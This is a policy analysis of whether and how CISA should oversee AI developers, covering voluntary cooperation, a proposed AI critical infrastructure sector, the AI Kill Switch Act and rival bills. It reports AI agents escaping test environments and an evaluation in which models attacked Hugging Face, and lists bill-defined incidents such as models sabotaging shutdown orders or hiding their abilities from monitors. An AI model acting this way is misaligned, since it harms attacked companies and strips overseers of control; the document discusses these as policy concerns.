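CISA could still be a valuable ally inside the government. When Treasury or the White House considers how to handle a dangerous model, CISA can explain what the model would do to a water utility. Advocates who have helped CISA's staff understand the risks of AI agents may therefore influence decisions that CISA does not make. The agency also has support in both parties. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) said in a June statement that CISA "must play a central role" in the partnership with industry on AI risks. Rep. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on military cyber policy, said that the administration had weakened CISA and that Congress should expand its capabilities, according to MeriTalk. But CISA can help only in discussions it takes part in, and it has been absent from the White House task force.

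CISA's advice can also become binding through contracts or legislation. A bank could copy the October practices into its contract with an AI developer, which would then have to follow them even though the government does not require it to. Legislators can make practices binding on a larger scale. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a proposal under which NIST would write standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of their actions, and CISA would help ensure that civilian agencies applied them. Congress can more easily require a practice that experts have already written down and some companies have tried.

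CISA also gives developers a civilian agency to talk to. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. A developer in such a dispute might prefer to discuss a security failure with an agency that does not want to use the model as a weapon. Foreign governments, some of which endorsed CISA's 2023 guidelines on AI security, may share that preference. These advantages are plausible, but there is no good public evidence that a developer has told CISA something about AI that it would have hidden from the NSA.

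### What partnership costs

Advocacy groups have few technical experts. An expert who spends three months commenting on a CISA guide can't spend that time helping a state legislature write an enforceable law or helping an AI company fix its monitoring. The guide may change nothing, since developers are free to ignore it. It could also do some harm if a developer cited its cooperation with CISA as a reason for Congress not to act. That is speculation in CISA's case, but companies in many industries have used voluntary standards to argue against regulation.

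A less obvious drawback of working through CISA is that it encourages people to treat AI safety as a branch of cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409 already defines covered frontier models by their hacking abilities. An official who hears about AI mainly from CISA will learn about stolen weights, unpatched software and escaped agents, but may not hear about a model that helps a terrorist grow a virus or deceives its developers during training.

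But cybersecurity has also drawn Congress toward the advocates' broader concerns, because legislators can understand a hacked company more easily than a hypothetical catastrophe. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the Office of Representative Lieu, described a bipartisan bill that would let DHS order the shutdown of models that threaten public safety or national security, even if the threat doesn't involve hacking. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, endorsed the idea of such controls in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, also from Lieu's office.

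How much a group gives up by working with CISA therefore depends on what the group works on. One that specializes in securing model weights or containing agents would give up little, because much of its expertise is useful to the agency. A group concerned mainly with engineered pathogens would do better to spend its time elsewhere.

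## Should CISA be given more power over AI developers?

There is a good case for requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to CISA, but a much weaker one for letting CISA order them to shut down a model. CISA's staff understand computer break-ins but have little experience testing AI models, and companies might tell the agency less if it could fine them. Some politicians and advocates would keep cooperation with CISA voluntary, while others would have it lead a new critical infrastructure sector for AI or enforce security standards on developers. Others would give any binding powers to a different body.

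### Keep CISA voluntary

Letting CISA fine AI developers could make them less willing to report incidents. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that an agent tried to escape from a test and failed. The company's lawyers have little reason to object to the engineer calling CISA if the agency can only help. If it can also fine the company for weak containment, the lawyers will want to approve everything the engineer says and may advise against calling at all. CISA's first leaders used this argument to win companies' cooperation. It is most persuasive for near misses, which outsiders would probably never discover.

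Companies worry about legal exposure. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the lawsuit protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The current extension expires on December 11.

The voluntary approach also has support in both parties. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a telecom security bill two years after the discovery that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. The bill would set up a group of officials and companies to write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

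There is little direct evidence that enforcement would make companies less open with CISA. CIRCIA might eventually provide some, but companies have no duty to report under it yet. CFATS is some evidence against the idea, because CISA could fine chemical plants under that program and the industry's trade groups still lobbied Congress to renew it. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to January 2025, also didn't share Krebs's enthusiasm for voluntary cooperation. She told a Senate hearing in September 2021 that subpoenas were too slow a way to enforce incident reporting and that she preferred fines, but Congress chose subpoenas.

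The main objection to keeping the system voluntary is that the possible harm is too large for that approach. At a Senate hearing on June 30, 2026, the witness Ramzanali said the scale of the problem was "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime" (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2026).

Trust also does not help a company report an escape it has not noticed, and developers may have missed most of the summer's escapes. According to Johnson, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it to, and nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can discuss.

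Other opponents of new rules would rely on courts and existing regulators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made this case at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2 (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He argued that the summer's hacks traced back to the people who designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs. The law could require those people to take reasonable care, he said, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices.

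At the same hearing, Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. CISA has spent more than four and a half years on the CIRCIA rule, which supports his point. But existing laws have gaps too. For example, the main federal hacking law requires intent. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing that law to make developers criminally liable.

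### Make AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, published *The Invisible Backbone*, which proposed giving AI its own sector, the 17th. Besides AI developers, the sector would cover data centers, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

The group mainly argues that other sectors increasingly depend on a few companies' models. If an attacker corrupts one of those models, the damage could spread to every hospital, bank or software company that has built on it. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their own secrets, but no single company can protect the whole chain of suppliers and customers. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense as lead agency because it already coordinates across departments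 and manages eight other sectors.

#### How designation works

The President can create a sector by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. After Congress ordered a review of the sectors in a 2021 law, CISA proposed four tests for a new one:

- Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
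- Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

The memorandum would name a sector risk management agency for AI. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who worked on infrastructure, told CyberScoop that designation makes federal services available, many of them free. These include help after an incident, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. Americans for Responsible Innovation also expects designation to lead to intelligence assessments of the sector's risks, and officials could share some of those assessments with companies.

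AI developers already fit in the information technology sector, which CISA leads, so they can ask for much of this help now. A separate AI sector would mainly bring them more attention and perhaps a dedicated staff.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not let CISA give developers orders. A president can choose which agency leads the government's work with a sector, but that agency needs authority from Congress to impose duties on companies. Federal regulators can give banks orders because of banking laws, which would still apply if the President removed financial services from the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

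Americans for Responsible Innovation says designation would subject the sector to incident reporting under CIRCIA. But CIRCIA covers companies in the sectors "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21," which dates from 2013, so a sector created later might not count. The largest developers will probably have to report anyway, as information technology companies.

Designation could also disappoint advocates who want AI development to slow down. The group's list of benefits includes faster construction of AI infrastructure, for example through simpler permits. Most of the threats it describes are attacks on AI, such as the theft of model weights, and a sector agency would spend much of its time protecting the companies these advocates want it to restrain.

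#### Why space and the bioeconomy missed out

CISA had proposed evaluating two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology and biotechnology). Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a commission created by Congress, recommended designating space systems in 2023. It noted that adversaries had already targeted these systems and that other sectors depended on them.

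President Biden's memorandum of April 2024 did not add space or the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of "many different sectors" and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI faces distinctive risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, and that no existing regulator covers them adequately. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy fairly well but is weaker against the objection to space, because AI is part of even more sectors than satellites are. The group's evidence that banks, power companies and agencies all use AI could support either conclusion.

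#### Doubts from former officials

Hayden expects AI to become critical infrastructure in some form, possibly within the existing sectors. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads, since Commerce and Treasury have had larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. He saw the same problem with space, where it was hard to find a lead agency because everyone in government had to agree on it.

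Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, believes the government will eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. He thinks CISA is well placed to lead an AI sector, but told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. Telling AI companies to copy them would therefore settle little about how an AI sector should work.

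#### The case against using infrastructure policy

In early 2024, *Critical Risks*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that the sectors were a poor foundation for AI regulation because the government had drawn them broadly after the September 11 attacks to collect information from as many industries as possible. The chemical sector includes makers of perfume and car paint, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the American economy.

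Defining critical infrastructure too broadly does little harm when an agency only wants to share warnings. But if Congress regulated AI across all the critical infrastructure sectors, companies might wait years to learn whether the rules applied to them. Mercatus gave the example of a 2023 bill on AI in critical infrastructure that was supposed to be narrow but would probably have covered a driverless taxi, because ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector. Mercatus considered CIRCIA less risky because it only requires reports and CISA was already narrowing the law's scope.

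This criticism applies most directly to rules for everyone who uses AI in infrastructure. A rule for frontier developers could avoid the problem by setting its own thresholds. Mercatus preferred a short list of the most important systems, and Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly proposes that the government identify "systemically important" AI companies. But if Congress regulated everything in an AI sector that stretches from chip factories to cloud platforms, the new sector would have the same problem as the older ones.

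### Let CISA audit developers and enforce standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to go beyond designation. Congress could tell CISA to form a task force to audit the physical, computer and personnel security of AI data centers. The task force would then work with companies on "enforceable security standards." The proposal does not specify who would enforce them or what the penalties would be.

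The economic argument for this is strong, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the people attacked with it rather than on the developer that failed to protect it. Morgan Plummer, the group's vice president of policy, told the December 2 hearing that Congress should also require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release and to report serious incidents to federal regulators.

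#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed plan for giving CISA power over developers is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would add a section to the title of the Homeland Security Act that contains CISA's founding provisions. The powers would formally belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, "acting through the Director" of CISA.

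CISA could change by rule which companies and models the law covered. Unless it did, the law would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million the previous year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident," which means one of the following:

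- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to restrict the model or shut it down. CISA would check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises. It could also subpoena documents and testimony. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this request would not suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

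Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, 800 times the basic maximum under CFATS. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that AI safety groups praised the bill. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down a model it has lost control of.

However, the bill has a large gap. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The draft is dated July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. OpenAI's models carried out that attack during an internal evaluation, so the bill might not cover the incident that drew attention to it. DHS could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model reaches another company's network,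 since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment." Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

The emergency power would also come too late for some purposes, because the Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. If a developer's tests showed that an unreleased model could help design a biological weapon, that result alone would not let the Secretary block the release.

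#### Could CISA do the job?

The bill gives CISA 90 days to write its main rules and authorizes no additional money. CISA seems unlikely to meet that deadline, given how long the CIRCIA rule has taken.

CISA could handle the number of companies, since far fewer train frontier models than ran high-risk chemical sites under CFATS. But inspecting an AI developer would be harder than checking the fence at a chemical site. To verify that a developer has really shut down a model, an inspector may have to search several data centers for copies and understand how the company's internal agents use them. CISA would have to compete for people with these skills against AI companies that pay far more, and it is still trying to replace the staff it lost in 2025.

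### Give binding power to another body

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have centered their plans on agencies other than CISA. On October 13, 2026, they wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. They asked for faster work on safety standards at NIST and its testing center, CAISI, with enough money and experts to do it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

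They also wanted CAISSI and the Energy Department's national laboratories to test advanced models, with help from qualified outsiders. The tests would look for biological and chemical dangers, hacking skills, and the ability to escape from test environments. This breadth is the best argument for their approach, because CISA has little expertise outside cybersecurity.

In a second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) released on November 17, senators proposed a clearer role for CISA. NIST would develop standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA would help banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses adopt the tools. The senators also proposed a national "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting people from it. CISA would therefore do its current work on a larger scale. The senators did not ask for any agency to be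 given the power to punish developers.

CAISSI would be poorly suited to hold that power. Like CISA, NIST is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it partly for that reason. Giving CAISSI enforcement power could damage companies' trust in it, as it might with CISA. CAISSI is also exposed to political pressure, as the reported order to stop publishing its test results suggests.

Congress could choose a department that already has enforcement experience, or create a new agency. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a testing program at the Energy Department, which has long handled nuclear secrets. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, probably a version of the same one (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders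 and Rep. Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would go further, banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A new agency could be designed for the task, but it would need years to hire staff and earn the respect of the companies it oversaw.

#### A board that investigates

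A board to investigate cyber and AI incidents would be a more modest change. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would establish one. The bill also calls for safeguards on federal agencies' AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

DHS tried something similar in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents and recommend improvements, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. The cyber board couldn't issue fines or subpoenas, but in 2024 it published a harsh report on the security failures that had let Chinese spies into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the board's members while they were studying the Salt Typhoon attacks. A board created by Congress would be harder to close, and one with subpoena power would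 not need a developer's invitation to investigate.

### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who would gain power or responsibility | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, acting through CISA | Introduced in the House on July 23; no sign of a vote |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Energy Department | Introduced in 2025; sponsors seeking a vote |
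| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal agency | Unveiled on September 23 |
| Warner and Cruz's telecom bill | A government-industry group, for voluntary practices only | Introduced in September |
| Cyber and AI review board | An investigative board | Proposed by November |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear; developers would face civil penalties | Outline released in November |

The SAFE AI Act comes from Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to Johnson, it would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously.

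Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will die and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, reported that experts expect them to examine CISA more closely and push harder on AI security. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, also expects aggressive oversight of the agency's budget cuts. Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's agreement, but a new law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

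### What divides the proposals

The disagreement is partly about whether companies would still confide in an agency that could punish them. Aviation suggests that people will report their mistakes even when a regulator can punish them, if a different agency collects the reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report hazards and mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The next year NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, so the threat of punishment gives pilots a reason to report.

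CIRCIA offers companies some of the same protection, because regulators generally cannot punish a company based solely on its report to CISA. The AI Kill Switch Act does not include this protection, so CISA could use a company's report against it. The Act would, however, exempt reports from public records requests and let the Secretary consider a voluntary disclosure when setting a fine.

People who accept the need for enforcement still disagree about whether one agency should both help companies and punish them. CISA did both under CFATS, with chemical inspectors in a different division from its cybersecurity advisers. For pipelines, TSA gave the orders and CISA supplied technical advice. The pipeline arrangement would suit AI better, because a developer whose model weights have just been stolen needs to speak frankly to the people helping it, which is hard if their colleagues may soon subpoena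 it.

CISA's shortage of staff is a serious objection to putting it in charge of regulating AI developers, though Congress could fix the shortage with funding and time. CISA would need far fewer staff if developers only had to report to it when their models harm others or escape control. It is already preparing to receive reports from a very large number of companies, and a few AI developers would add little to the workload. CIRCIA doesn't already require these reports, because it applies only to the victims of incidents. Congress could extend CIRCIA's protections to developers' reports and let another agency set and enforce security standards.

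CISA's political standing is harder to fix. Trump's grievance over the 2020 election has already hurt the agency, and an AI program there could suffer in the next dispute. Moving the program to Commerce or a new department would avoid that grievance, but the program would still answer to the same President. An administration could also misuse a shutdown power against a company that had angered it. If DHS had held such a power during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some people might have suspected misuse. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring public reasons and quick court review for each order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after every order, but it sets no deadline for the court's decision.
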